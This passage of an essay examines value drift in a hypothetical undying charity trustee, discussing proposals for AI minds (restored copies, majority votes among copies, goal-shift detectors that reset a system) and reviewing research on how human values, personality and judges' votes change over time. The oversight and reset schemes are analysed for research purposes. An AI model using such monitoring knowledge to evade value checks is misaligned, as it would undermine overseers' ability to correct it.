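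Restoring an old copy is harder, because it knows nothing about what has happened since. A trustee reset every morning to its state in 1700 wouldn't drift, but it wouldn't know the current petitioners, the law or the price of bread. Forethought accepts that a system can't be constantly reset and still act competently. It suggests that systems with long experience could do the work while less experienced copies supervised them. For example, one copy of the trustee could run the charity for decades, while a recently restored copy had to approve any large loan. If the restored copy ran 100 times as fast as a person, it could spend three subjective years studying the modern world in about 11 days.

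Forethought also suggests asking several copies with slightly different backgrounds to judge independently, and following the majority. Suppose the trustee has five copies, and each has a 10% chance of drifting in the course of a decade. For a majority to drift, at least three must do so. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five and five ways to choose four, so the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

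or about 0.9%. The vote reduces the risk by more than nine-tenths, but only if the copies drift for separate reasons. The middle column of the table assumes that there is a 5% chance of something affecting every copy at once, and that each copy also has enough separate risk to bring its total to 10%.

| Number of copies | Chance that a majority drifts, if all causes are separate | If about half the risk is shared | If all of it is shared |
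|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 10% |

If half the risk is shared, going from five copies to eleven makes almost no difference. The trustee's copies would probably share much of it, since they began as the same mind. If they also read the same newspapers and dealt with the same grateful tenants, they might all learn to flatter in the same decade. Sending some of them to work for another charity in another country would probably help more than adding copies.

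The trustee would also have to act on the result. If nobody corrects the copies, each has about a 65% chance of having drifted after a century, and there is a 77% chance that most of them have, so voting by then is worse than relying on a single copy. If the trustee replaced the outvoted copies every decade with ones that shared the majority's values, the chance that most copies would have drifted at some point in the century would be about 8%.

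A good argument can also change all five copies in the same way. If they all turn against slavery because the argument against it is sound, they will vote for the change, whereas a single copy that picked up an odd prejudice will be outvoted. Voting therefore has an advantage over locking a value in place, but a fallacy that convinces all five copies would pass the vote too.

### What the stored values say about a new case

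Suppose the copy from 1700 has always thought it wrong to spy on tenants. In 2026 the charity considers installing electricity meters that record each household's use every half hour, which would show when people were at home. Nobody has altered the copy since 1700, but the trustee can't work out from that whether to install the meters.

Forethought suggests waking the stored mind and asking it to judge. It has slept since 1700, so unrelated events can't have made its values drift. But it needs to learn about electricity, bills and data before it can say anything useful, and the explanation may determine its answer. It may see no harm in the electricity meter if someone compares it to a candle-seller's account book, but may object if they compare it to a landlord spying through the keyhole.

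The trustee could wake several copies, brief each differently, and let them criticize one another's briefings. Forethought thinks this would remove much of the arbitrariness but perhaps not all of it. If the copies still disagreed and the trustee feared drift enough, it could choose something safe but second-best, such as keeping the old meters, and avoid the question from then on. Each such decision might do little harm, but over a few centuries the trustee might refuse so many new things that it could no longer run a charity.

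Forethought acknowledges that these precautions can prevent all kinds of change, including change from reflection and learning. For example, it suggests that a supervisor could use tools that detect a large shift in another system's goals without looking at the reasons, so that the reasons couldn't corrupt the supervisor too. In 1760 such a supervisor would have noticed the trustee turning against slavery and reset it without reading the accounts that had changed the trustee's mind.

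### The value drift dilemma

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a value drift dilemma for the designer of an AGI, using the belief that torture is bad as his example. If the designer doesn't lock in that value, nobody can work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking it in means the AGI can't grow morally in that respect and will be brittle when the world changes.

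Even a fixed aversion to torture is brittle. It is hard to imagine wanting to reconsider the aversion itself, but a mind would still have to decide what counts as torture. Forethought suggests that testers could check whether a digital mind's goals have changed by interviewing thousands of copies of it, putting some in highly stressful situations and giving some drugs. A trustee with a fixed aversion to torture would have to decide whether it could test its own copies this way. It might conclude that the tests are torture, even if they are the best available way to protect its aversion to torture.

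Byrnes finds both leaving values open and fixing them intuitively unacceptable. He writes that he alternately rejected plans for doing one or the other until he began to suspect there was no solution. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that people would face even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to leave values open, as human society does now, and rely on the AGI's own foresight.

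This answer leaves the decision to the AGI, which could still choose to lock its values. The result would depend on what it cared about when it chose. In 1700 the trustee might have used its foresight to protect honesty, charity and property rights, including the right to own slaves. Byrnes's approach is therefore safest for a mind that already cares about finding its own mistakes. He wants an AGI of that kind, which he describes as a truth-seeking, disagreeable nerd.

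The AGI would also have to predict changes that, according to the first half of the dilemma, nobody can predict, though it would have better means of trying than a human. The trustee could run 100 copies of itself at 100 times human speed and see after one calendar year what a subjective century had done to them. If 90 of them had become misers, it would know it had a problem. One of Byrnes's commenters proposes something similar, an AI that predicts where a series of self-modifications will lead and refuses to begin if they end in torture. The commenter warns that such an AI shouldn't reject a change merely because it would lose an arbitrary concept it started with.

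But the 100 copies would need a realistic world to live in, and no simulation the trustee could have built in 1700 would have included photography or digital petitioners. The copies would show the trustee how it might change in a world like its own. This would help it foresee the slow effects of power or flattery, but it would be much less help with the effects of an invention nobody has thought of.

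The AGI must also care enough about its future values to act on what it foresees. Byrnes's optimist hopes that it will see its life as a story and want both the present and future parts to be good. The pessimist answers that the two will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the AGI will then give the future enough weight. The optimist admits that the plan might fail. I think the pessimist is more convincing about humanlike minds, since people often see a bad habit forming and do nothing about it for years.

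A mind could also fix only part of its outlook. MacAskill notes that the values which persist may include a procedure for reflecting on and changing them. The trustee might fix only a rule that any large change in its values needs the consent of several restored copies, each having heard the case in a different order. It could also give an outsider the power to suspend the rule, as the Russian's wife could in effect do with the gift of land. This would stop many kinds of drift while allowing some revision. But much would depend on who briefed the copies. If planters alone briefed them in 1760, the copies would probably vote to keep lending to slave traders.

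## How much people's values change over a lifetime

The trustee's decision whether to fix its values depended on how likely they were to drift over the next century. Nobody has observed a mind for that long, but psychologists have questioned the same people about their values over more than a decade, and about their personalities over half a century. Political scientists have tracked the votes of American judges who hold office for life. These records give a rough idea of how fast human values change and, less reliably, of whether they would ever stop changing.

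### Three measures of change

When researchers call people's values stable, they may mean that people keep their rank order within a group, that the group's average stays the same, or that each person changes very little. Suppose four of the trustee's clerks fill in a questionnaire at age 30 and again at 50, and get scores out of 100 for how much they care about tradition. The table shows two ways their scores might change.

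| | Score at 30 | Score at 50 if everyone gains 10 points | Score at 50 if neighbours swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Clara | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| David | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| Group average | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Correlation with scores at 30 | – | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average distance moved | – | 10 | 20 |

If every clerk gains 10 points, the old and new scores correlate perfectly, so a study that reported only the correlation would show no change. If clerks with neighbouring scores swap places, the average stays at 50, even though each clerk's score has changed by 20 points instead of 10.

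The distance an individual moves matters most for the trustee, which is one mind and not a group. Researchers mostly report correlations and averages, because they can't easily tell a real change in one person from a careless answer. If the spread of scores stays the same, though, the correlation r also shows how far people typically move relative to the group's average. The standard deviation of their movements is

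σ√(2(1 − r))

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With σ at 10 points, this comes to about 4.5 points if r is 0.9, 10 points if r is 0.5 and 14 points if r is zero.

### Twelve years of values in the Netherlands

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 in 2008. Seven times between 2008 and 2020, they answered the same 36 questions about values such as equality, an exciting life and obedience. The study grouped the answers into nine broader values and scored each one relative to the person's own average, so a score for security, for example, shows how much somebody cares about security compared with their other values.

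The correlation between people's scores in 2008 and 2020 averaged 0.44 across the nine values. Self-direction, which includes freedom and independence, was the most stable value at 0.48, and power was the least stable at 0.38. The study also compared how each person ranked the nine values in both years. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.70, but it was below 0.47 for a quarter of the sample, and a few people almost reversed their rankings.

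Average values changed mainly among the youngest people, who were about 21 at the start. They came to care less about excitement and power and more about security, self-direction and other people's welfare. Their average interest in excitement fell by roughly half a point, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.8 in people's starting levels. The oldest group's averages hardly changed. Concern for conformity, achievement and hedonism stayed level in every generation, although younger generations cared more about hedonism than older ones.

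The researchers also estimated how much individual trends differ among similar people. For benevolence, which includes qualities such as helpfulness and forgiveness, the variation in trends implies that 12-year changes had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, compared with about 0.4 for starting levels. Some people's rank within the group therefore changed a fair amount, even though the group's average hardly changed.

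These figures may slightly understate how much people's values change. The study kept only the 24% of the original respondents who answered all seven times, and people whose lives changed a great deal may have been more likely to drop out. The youngest group had only 106 members, and the scores for excitement and power came from one question each.

Other studies disagree about which way the averages move. Leijen and colleagues report that Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,434 adults in New Zealand, aged 25 to 71, for three years and found that they came to care more about others, security and tradition, and less about openness to change. In the Netherlands, the two parts of openness moved in opposite directions, with self-direction rising and excitement falling in every generation but the oldest.

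How values appear to change with age also depends on when people are surveyed. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes Cheung and Lucas's analysis of German surveys. In surveys from the early 1990s, the importance people placed on family peaked at about age 30 and was lower at around 60. In surveys from 2004 and 2008, it peaked at the same age and then stayed fairly level. Someone who studied only the earlier surveys might have thought that people naturally care less about their families as they approach old age.

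### Lasting changes and passing ones

The Dutch correlation was 0.53 after one year, from 2008 to 2009, and 0.44 after 12 years. If lasting changes had caused the whole first-year drop from 1 and continued at the same rate, the correlation after 12 years would have been below 0.001. Most of the first-year drop must therefore come from careless answers, vague questions and passing moods.

If such noise weakens both correlations equally, dividing one by the other removes it, giving 0.44/0.53, or about 0.83. On this rough estimate, people's underlying values kept most of their rank order over the 11 years after the first, and the correlation fell by about 1.7% a year.

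Kiley and Vaisey (2020) developed a more careful test in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, comparing two accounts of what happens when somebody changes an answer. On the active updating account, the new answer becomes the person's starting point, and they keep it until something else changes it. On the settled dispositions account, each person has a baseline, and their answers vary around it without changing it.

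Three surveys are enough to compare these accounts. If people have settled baselines, their first and second answers should predict their third equally well. If people update, the second answer should predict the third better, because it includes any change since the first.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the American General Social Survey, using data from 2006 to 2014, when the survey interviewed each person three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for about 40% of the questions. For most of the others, a person's second answer predicted their third only slightly better than their first did.

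One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of these changes had been lasting, about half of the 257 should have kept the new answer at the third interview. 147 did, about 18 more than expected, and that excess is less than 1% of the sample.

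This probably underestimates lasting change. If some people changed for good and half of the others kept the new answer by chance, then 37 of the 147 who kept it changed for good. That is still only 1.6% of the sample.

People updated their views more on issues that were changing in public life. This was true of all six questions about gay rights, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. Lasting change was also more common in party membership, churchgoing and gun ownership than in private opinions. Someone who joins a church makes friends there who expect them to come back, and a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. The trustee's values might likewise last longer if they had become part of its contracts, staff and reputation.

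In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley analysed the same questions with another statistical method. They analysed 536 cases, each a single question in one of three groups of respondents. The settled account fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating account in 16%. The rest were unclear.

Both studies measure how people's views change relative to one another's, so they can miss a change that affects everyone equally. Four years is also very short compared with the trustee's life. Suppose that every two years a random 1% of people permanently switch sides on a yes-or-no question. After 50 years, about 20% would be on the opposite side from where they started, and after 300 years about 48% would be, close to the 50% expected if everyone had picked a side at random. At that rate, which a four-year survey can barely detect,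 the trustee's original opinion would eventually tell us almost nothing about its current one.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the results of such short surveys conflict with growing evidence that people change after major life transitions. It uses six long-running surveys and a model that allows for both early influences and later change. A preprint, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, suggests that researchers disagree partly because they have asked whether people change but not how much. It examines 609 questions in seven surveys from five countries and finds that many people change, but usually only a little.

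### Personality over longer periods

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* mentions only a handful of studies that have followed adults' values over time. The longest it describes followed German adults for 26 years. For longer periods, the best available substitute is research on personality traits such as conscientiousness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low moods).

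Personality is an imperfect substitute for values because it reveals little about what somebody is trying to achieve. The trustee could be equally conscientious while lending to slave traders and while campaigning against them, so a study that measured only its personality could find no change and miss the most important one in its life.

Personality also seems more stable than values. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) reports correlations between 0.66 and 0.80 over 12 years for the five main traits in 1,110 Mexican-origin adults. The Dutch figure for values over 12 years was 0.44. Part of the difference may come from the questionnaires, since a noisier one gives a lower correlation even if people change no faster.

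*Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) followed a large American sample for 50 years, and says that very few studies cover so much of a life. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) covered a longer interval. Teachers had rated 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics at about 14. In 2012 the researchers traced as many of them as they could, and 174 rated themselves at 77 and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too.

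The change of raters makes such a comparison hard to interpret. A teacher sees a child in class, while a 77-year-old rating themselves knows their own private worries and intentions. If the teacher's rating and the child's own would have correlated at only 0.4 on the same day, a correlation of 0.4 after 63 years could mean that nobody's personality had changed. The people who could still take part at 77 may also have been unusually healthy or dependable.

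Combining many shorter studies is another way to estimate long-term change. *Beyond stability* (1992) reports estimates that Conley made in 1984 from 60 studies of adults. After correction for error, the year-to-year correlation was 0.995 for intelligence, 0.98 for extraversion and neuroticism, and 0.93 for people's opinions of themselves and their lives. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor each year, 0.98 falls to 0.36 after 50 years and 0.002 after 300. For intelligence, the correlation would still be 0.22 after 300 years.

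Small errors in the yearly figure make a large difference over such periods. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) discusses data with correlations of at least 0.83 over 20 years after correction for error, which implies a yearly figure above 0.99. At exactly 0.99, the correlation after 50 years would be 0.61 rather than 0.36. *Personality Stability and Change*, a more recent meta-analysis, notes that earlier ones had relatively few studies to draw on, many with small samples.

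### Two curves that agree for fifty years

These calculations assume that everything about a person's standing fades eventually. But part of it might never fade. Let a be that permanent part, and let s be the share of the rest that persists from one year to the next. The correlation between people's standing now and their standing t years ago is then

r(t) = a + (1 − a)sᵗ

The table compares a case in which everything fades slowly with one in which 40% never fades and the rest fades faster.

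| Years | a = 0, s = 0.985 | a = 0.4, s = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

A study that tested people at 20 and again at 70 could not distinguish these cases. After 300 years, the first group's original standing would barely predict its present one, while the second group's would be nearly as predictive as it was after 100. The curves also differ by several hundredths after 10 or 20 years, but measurement noise could easily hide that.

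Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, found the same ambiguity in real data. Published correlations between repeated tests of adults' main personality traits averaged about 0.65. Both a curve that eventually falls to zero and one that levels off at about 0.55 fit these correlations. They concluded that telling the two curves apart requires testing the same people at least three times, and preferably many more.

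A reanalysis of 3,218 correlations from 124 samples, with more than 50,000 participants, examined whether some part of personality is permanent. Its main example was neuroticism up to the age of 30. The correlation between how children ranked in neuroticism at age one and how they ranked later fell quickly at first, then levelled off at between 0.20 and 0.30.

They explained this with a model in which three things affect a person. Chance events push people in unpredictable directions. People also choose and influence their surroundings, which then influence them, as when a sociable person makes outgoing friends and becomes more sociable. A constant factor also pulls each person back towards a particular level. When they removed the constant factor, the predicted correlations fell to zero and the typical error of the model's predictions rose from 0.19 to 0.25. The constant factor works much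 like the inborn drives that stopped the trustee's random walk from spreading.

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, combined long-term studies using a model that separates stable influences, changing influences and error. Stable influences accounted for 83% of the differences in personality that remained after error was removed, so a in the formula is about 0.83. For life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, changing influences accounted for 42% to 56%, so a would be 0.44 to 0.58. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) puts the stable share for personality at about 70%.

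Neither figure is for values. If values behave like personality traits, most of a person's standing relative to others might last indefinitely, but if they behave more like self-esteem, about half of it would be lost. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people would eventually be about 6 points from where they started, relative to the group, with *a* = 0.83, and typically about 10 points away with *a* = 0.5.

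### How errors of measurement distort the estimate

If a questionnaire is only partly reliable, the observed correlation between people's scores at two times is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. In the data that Fraley and Roberts used, the average reliability was 0.72. A trait that never changed would therefore show a correlation of about 0.72 whether people were retested after one year or fifty. Anyone who ignored measurement error would think people had changed a lot in the first year and then stopped.

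Random error of this kind makes the estimate of *a* too small. If *a* is really 0.83, the observed correlation would level off at about 0.60, close to the 0.55 in one of Fraley and Roberts's curves for adults. Correcting for error would bring the two estimates closer together, at least if the questionnaires were about equally reliable.

Other errors can make values look more stable than they are. Some people always tick the highest box, and others always describe themselves more kindly than their friends would. Vaisey and Kiley point out that their model can't distinguish such a lasting bias from a settled disposition. Someone who exaggerated their honesty in the same way for fifty years would seem to have a very stable concern for honesty, even if their actual concern had changed.

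Even a perfect measurement would not show that the permanent part is truly permanent. Fraley and Roberts suggest that it might come from genes, but also from constant surroundings, such as a family or community that keeps expecting the same things of a person. A person can live in one kind of community for fifty years, but the trustee could not for 300, so any part of its character that depended on other people's expectations would not last.

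Like a twin study, the formula also describes only differences between people, so it would miss a drive that everyone shared equally.

Finally, the formula assumes that people's scores stay equally spread out, but in an unlimited random walk the spread would keep growing. Suppose the scores of a group of undying minds start with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each mind's score changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point a year. After 300 years, the standard deviation of the group's scores would be 20 points, and their correlation with the starting scores would be 0.5. Yet a typical mind would have moved about 17 points, which is further than if the group's spread had stayed constant and the correlation had fallen to zero. One should therefore check whether people become more varied as they get older before treating a high correlation as a sign that a mind would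 stay near its original values.

### Judges who hold office for life

Most people in these surveys have employers, neighbours and relatives who can make life difficult for them if their opinions become too strange. The trustee has a secure position and a great deal of power. US Supreme Court justices are a closer comparison in this respect. They hold office for life, and their votes are a public record of how they decide cases.

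Martin and Quinn's *Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court* reports that most scholars had assumed justices' policy positions stay the same throughout their careers. The assumption is natural because justices usually join the court after many years in law or politics. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) tested it on votes from 1937 to 2005.

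Counting how often each justice voted for the liberal side would not reliably measure changes in their views, because the cases change too. Suppose a justice favours moderate limits on police searches and opposes strict ones. If lawyers mostly ask for strict limits in 1970 and moderate ones in 1990, the justice will vote for the liberal side more often in 1990, even though their views are the same.

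The method places justices on a single line from liberal to conservative, and gives each case a point on that line that divides the justices likely to vote one way from those likely to vote the other. It estimates these points and the justices' positions together, from who voted with whom. A justice who used to side with the conservatives when the Court split, and later sides with the liberals, moves left on the line.

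Justices who never served together can be compared through colleagues they shared. Earl Warren served with William Brennan, and Brennan later served with Antonin Scalia, so Brennan's votes help put the other two on the same scale. The method also assumes that each justice's position changes smoothly from one year to the next.

Of 26 US Supreme Court justices who served for at least ten terms, 22 (about 85%) changed position. Twelve moved to the left, seven moved to the right, and three moved in more complicated ways, such as changing direction. Only Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart and Clarence Thomas showed no drift.

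Their paths differed. Warren became more liberal after his first two terms and was steady from 1955. Anthony Kennedy moved left early on and stayed roughly steady from the early 1990s. David Souter was near the middle of the Court when he arrived in 1990 and kept moving left for years. William Rehnquist also moved left, though newspapers still described him as a reliable conservative when he died.

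Some of these changes affected the law. Epstein and colleagues think that if Sandra Day O'Connor had kept her original views, she would probably not have cast the deciding vote in 2003 to uphold the University of Michigan law school's use of race in admissions. They also find that presidents can predict fairly well how a justice they appoint will vote in the justice's first term, but that most justices' positions fluctuate within their first ten years on the Court.

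Comparing justices with their colleagues could miss a change they all share, such as the whole Court becoming more tolerant or more cruel over a century. If all the justices move equally far in the same direction, their votes relative to one another look the same as before, so the method counts their shift as a change in the cases.

A measure based on voting patterns may misjudge a justice whose views stay the same while the other justices' views change. Harry Blackmun said that the Supreme Court had moved and he hadn't. If his colleagues had all become more conservative together, the voting patterns could look much as they would if he alone had become more liberal. His record on the death penalty is harder to explain this way. In 1972 he dissented when the Court struck down existing death penalty laws, and in 1994 he announced that he would no longer take part in trying to make the death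 penalty work. He also once said he would be disappointed in a justice who didn't grow and develop on the Court.

Blackmun might have defended his new position to his younger self with arguments from two decades of capital cases. If the younger man would have accepted them, the change was revision in the sense used for the trustee, even though Epstein and colleagues call any such movement drift. Voting records can't show whether he would have accepted them. Votes also don't always reflect a judge's values, since a judge who hates executions may still think the constitution allows them.

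The direction of the changes doesn't suggest that power shifts everyone's values the same way. Of the 19 justices who moved steadily left or right, 12 moved left. If each had been equally likely to move either way, 12 or more would have moved left about 18% of the time. The study also has no comparison group of similar lawyers without secure power, so it can't show whether holding such power made the justices change more than they otherwise would have.

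Differences between the studies may explain why 22 of 26 justices drifted while very few adults in the surveys made lasting changes. The surveys covered four years, while these justices served for at least ten and some for more than thirty. Each justice also cast many votes a year, so researchers could detect changes that they would miss with three answers to a questionnaire. Justices also have to keep hearing both sides argue about difficult questions, which most survey respondents never do.

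The trustee's job resembles a justice's because petitioners bring it new cases every day. But a justice has eight colleagues with equal votes, who can answer a bad argument and outvote the justice who made it. The trustee decides alone, so the justices' records may be weak evidence of how far its values would move without equals to disagree with it.

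## Whether people stiffen because they age or because they have learned

In the Dutch survey, average values changed mainly among the youngest people and hardly at all among the oldest. This supports opposite forecasts for an undying mind, depending on why people become harder to change. If it is because their brains deteriorate, the trustee is at little risk. But if it is because they have already learned so much, the trustee should be harder to change than any human, because it has been learning since 1700.

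People may also stiffen for other reasons. The brain may follow a timetable that makes it easy to influence in youth and then ends that period, regardless of how much a person has learned. Adults also settle into jobs, marriages and circles of friends, which give them reasons to stay as they are.

| Cause of stiffening | What people should be like | What the trustee should be like |
|---|---|---|
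| The brain deteriorates | Less able to learn as their brains decline | Unaffected, unless its designers imitate ageing |
| A period of development ends | Much harder to change after youth, whatever they have learned | Affected only if its designers copy the timetable |
| Experience accumulates | Harder to change every year until they die | Harder to change every century |
| Roles and company settle | Hardest to change in middle age, and easier after they retire or lose friends | Hard to change for as long as it keeps its job and its friends |

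Several of these causes could affect the same person. Evidence from old age helps to separate them, because people keep gaining experience after they have lost their jobs and many of their friends.

### The years when political opinions form

*Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) compared two hypotheses. Under the impressionable years hypothesis, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become much less open and stay that way. Under the increasing persistence hypothesis, they become gradually more resistant throughout life. The study used American election surveys from 1956–1960, 1972–1976 and 1980, each of which questioned the same people repeatedly, and a statistical model that separated real changes of opinion from unreliable answers. Attitudes were least stable between 18 and 25, and more stable during the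 rest of adulthood. *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) counts this among several studies that support the impressionable years hypothesis.

Unstable opinions don't prove that somebody is easy to influence. A 22-year-old who has just left home and started work may meet more reasons to change in a year than a 50-year-old meets in ten. *Opening “Openness to Change”* tries to remove this difference by studying Watergate, the scandal that forced President Nixon to resign in 1974, because Americans of all ages lived through it. Its results support the impressionable years hypothesis, which suggests that young people give new information more weight rather than just encountering more of it.

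That still leaves the cause open. A 20-year-old might have reacted strongly to Watergate because their brain was young, or because they had only a few years of politics to compare it with. A 60-year-old could compare it with what they remembered of every president since Coolidge.

### How long an event keeps its influence

Comparing people of different ages in a single survey can't settle the matter either. Suppose people born each year care one point less about tradition than those born the year before, and nobody ever changes. Surveys would look the same if everyone gained a point with each year of age but social change lowered everyone's score by a point each calendar year. Because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, no amount of survey data can distinguish these two accounts without a further assumption.

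Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, avoid this problem by measuring the events that people in each cohort lived through. They give each year a score, which is the president's approval rating minus 50, with the sign reversed if the president is a Democrat. Eisenhower's 71% in 1960 gives +21 for the Republicans, and Kennedy's 88% in 1961 gives −38. The lasting influence of politics on a voter of age *a* is then proportional to

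w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₐxₐ

where xᵢ is the score for the year when the voter was *i* years old, and wᵢ is how strong an impression events leave at that age. The model allows separately for the voter's present age and for the election in question. It estimates the weights from 215,693 answers given between 1960 and 2016 by people born in 1937 or later.

Political events in early childhood have almost no lasting effect on which party people prefer. Events carry the most weight between the ages of 14 and 24, and at about 18 their weight is nearly three times as large as later in life. It falls to zero at around 60, though a generation's preferred party is more or less settled by 40.

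Voters give extra weight to the oldest evidence from their adult lives, and accumulated experience alone wouldn't produce this pattern. When the trustee averaged sixty years of loan repayments, the reading from year 20 counted exactly as much as the one from year 50. The earlier reading moved the estimate further when it arrived, but later readings diluted its effect. In the version where the world slowly changes, with a settled learning rate of 9.5%, the reading from year 50 would count about 20 times as much as the one from year 20.

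This could happen because an impressionable period ends, or because people interpret later events through an early loyalty, as the two copies did when they heard the same arguments in different orders. For example, a young Republican might blame the next Democratic president for a recession but excuse the next Republican president for one. An undying mind could easily do the same, because it would only need a first opinion.

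Even so, later events can undo early impressions. Ghitza and colleagues describe white voters born in 1952, who grew up during the popular early years of Kennedy and Johnson and leaned strongly towards the Democrats. After 1968, about 25 years of mostly pro-Republican events brought them back to roughly neutral. If each later year counts a third as much as one of the 11 years from age 14 to 24, then 33 later years can cancel out the formative period, and the trustee has had more than 300. If later years count for nothing, the trustee could remain loyal to the party of its youth however long it lives.

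So it matters a great deal whether the weight on new events becomes small or reaches zero. The study is least informative about this because none of its respondents was older than 79. It also found that elections still affected older voters. Among Southern whites and minority voters, a particular election swung 70-year-olds about as much as 18-year-olds. Among other white voters, the swing may have been anywhere from equal to 40% larger for the young. An election can apparently move an old voter a long way and leave them no different four years later, like the survey respondents whose answers moved around a settled baseline.

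The pattern was less than half as strong among minority voters. Ghitza and colleagues suggest this may be partly because many Hispanic and Asian American voters spent their formative years in other countries. Such immigrants could help test why people stiffen. Someone who arrives at 40 has a middle-aged brain but hardly any experience of American politics. If people stiffen because of experience, this person should react to their first few presidents almost as strongly as an 18-year-old does. If people stiffen because an early period of development ends, this person should react weakly. The surveys didn't distinguish minority groups consistently enough to test this.

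Party preference is also an imperfect guide to values. Someone who has voted for the same party for fifty years may have changed their views on trade, war and race several times as the party's positions changed.

### Openness that returns in old age

Visser and Krosnick tried to change people's minds directly. In their first experiment, they described a war between two imaginary countries to 1,511 American adults and asked whether the United States should intervene. They then asked the adults whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46% said they would. In the fitted curve, this share fell by about 14 percentage points between age 18 and the early 60s, then rose by about five points by age 89.

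The second experiment used interviews from 1986 with 1,113 people in the San Francisco area. They gave their views on four policies about race and heard an objection to each view. For example, supporters of preferential college admission for black students heard that it might mean fewer places for qualified whites. Almost three-quarters of the participants said they would change their minds on at least one policy, and middle-aged people were the least likely to do so.

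A third experiment, with 505 adults in Ohio, compared people's opinions instead of asking them whether they would change. Interviewers asked half of them what they thought of global warming before a series of questions about its possible effects, and the other half afterwards. Those who had thought about the effects first were more likely to call global warming bad. The difference between the two halves was largest among the youngest and oldest adults.

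People who are 80 have the most experience, yet they are not the hardest to change, which counts against the idea that experience makes people stiffen. Visser and Krosnick suggest some explanations: old people lose friends who shared their opinions, go through changes such as retirement, and may become less able to think of counterarguments.

Careless answers could account for some of the late rise. Krosnick and Alwin had earlier found that attitudes seemed less stable among the oldest people, but only because their answers were less reliable. In the experiment about the war, fewer than half of people said they would change their minds, so random answers would have raised that share. With four policies, random answers would produce at least one change of mind about 94% of the time. But careless answers can't explain the result in Ohio, since they would make the two halves of the sample more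 alike. The Ohio experiment is therefore the most persuasive of the three, though it was the smallest. In all three, the effects of age were weak and people of different ages belonged to different cohorts, though the researchers controlled for education, sex and race.

Tyler and Schuller (1991) challenged the belief that old people are closed to experience. As Visser and Krosnick describe the study, Tyler and Schuller asked people about experiences that might have changed their attitudes. Younger adults reported some of these experiences more often, but the link between how good or bad an experience was and a person's later attitude was strongest among older people. Tyler and Schuller concluded that older adults were more open to change when something happened to them. Visser and Krosnick reply that attitudes could instead affect the experiences people report. Someone who expects officials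 to be rude may provoke rudeness, notice it more, or remember it afterwards.

Older people tend to like certainty more than younger people do. *Age differences in conservatism* studied 2,373 people in Belgium and 939 in Poland, and found that older people were more conservative on social and cultural questions but not on economic ones. Lower openness to experience and a greater need for closure, which is a wish for definite answers, explained part of the difference. But comparing people of different ages can't show whether the older ones became more conservative or grew up in more conservative times. Someone can also hold conservative opinions and be willing to reconsider them.

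People can become easier to persuade without becoming better at revising their values for good reasons. They may, for example, give up an opinion because they can no longer think of the answer to a bad argument. If decline causes much of the openness of old age, the trustee's designers should be glad to leave it out.

### A job that never ends

Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, propose that people in their forties and fifties are hardest to persuade partly because they are in charge. Others expect a manager to be firm, and managers come to expect it of themselves. In an earlier experiment that they describe, people randomly assigned to play managers were more likely than those playing subordinates to prefer being thought stubborn rather than wishy-washy.

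American survey data support the first part of the explanation. Among 912 workers, authority over others rose until middle age and then fell. A census survey of more than 800,000 adults showed the same pattern for management jobs.

Eaton and colleagues showed an argument against the death penalty to 1,449 people who supported it or were neutral. Men's opinions changed least in middle age. Men who spent most or all of their working time supervising others changed their opinions less than those who didn't, and taking this into account reduced the apparent effect of age. Women also had the most power at work in middle age, but neither their age nor their power predicted how much their opinions changed. The researchers suggest that women may face a conflict between what people expect of a boss and what they expect of a woman, though they say the result could be peculiar to this sample or topic.

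This is modest evidence, because power explained only part of the pattern and only in men. If it is right, though, it is bad news for the trustee. Fewer people expect firmness from a human manager after retirement. The trustee has held authority since 1700 and will not retire, so people still expect the same firmness from it as from someone in middle age.

Changing the trustee's job might help with this, though changing its brain would not. Its donors could require it to spend one decade in five as a junior clerk at another charity. It would keep everything it had learned, but for those ten years nobody would admire it for refusing to change its mind. The donors could also use the arrangement to find out how much of its firmness came from its position.

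### A period of learning that drugs reopen in mice

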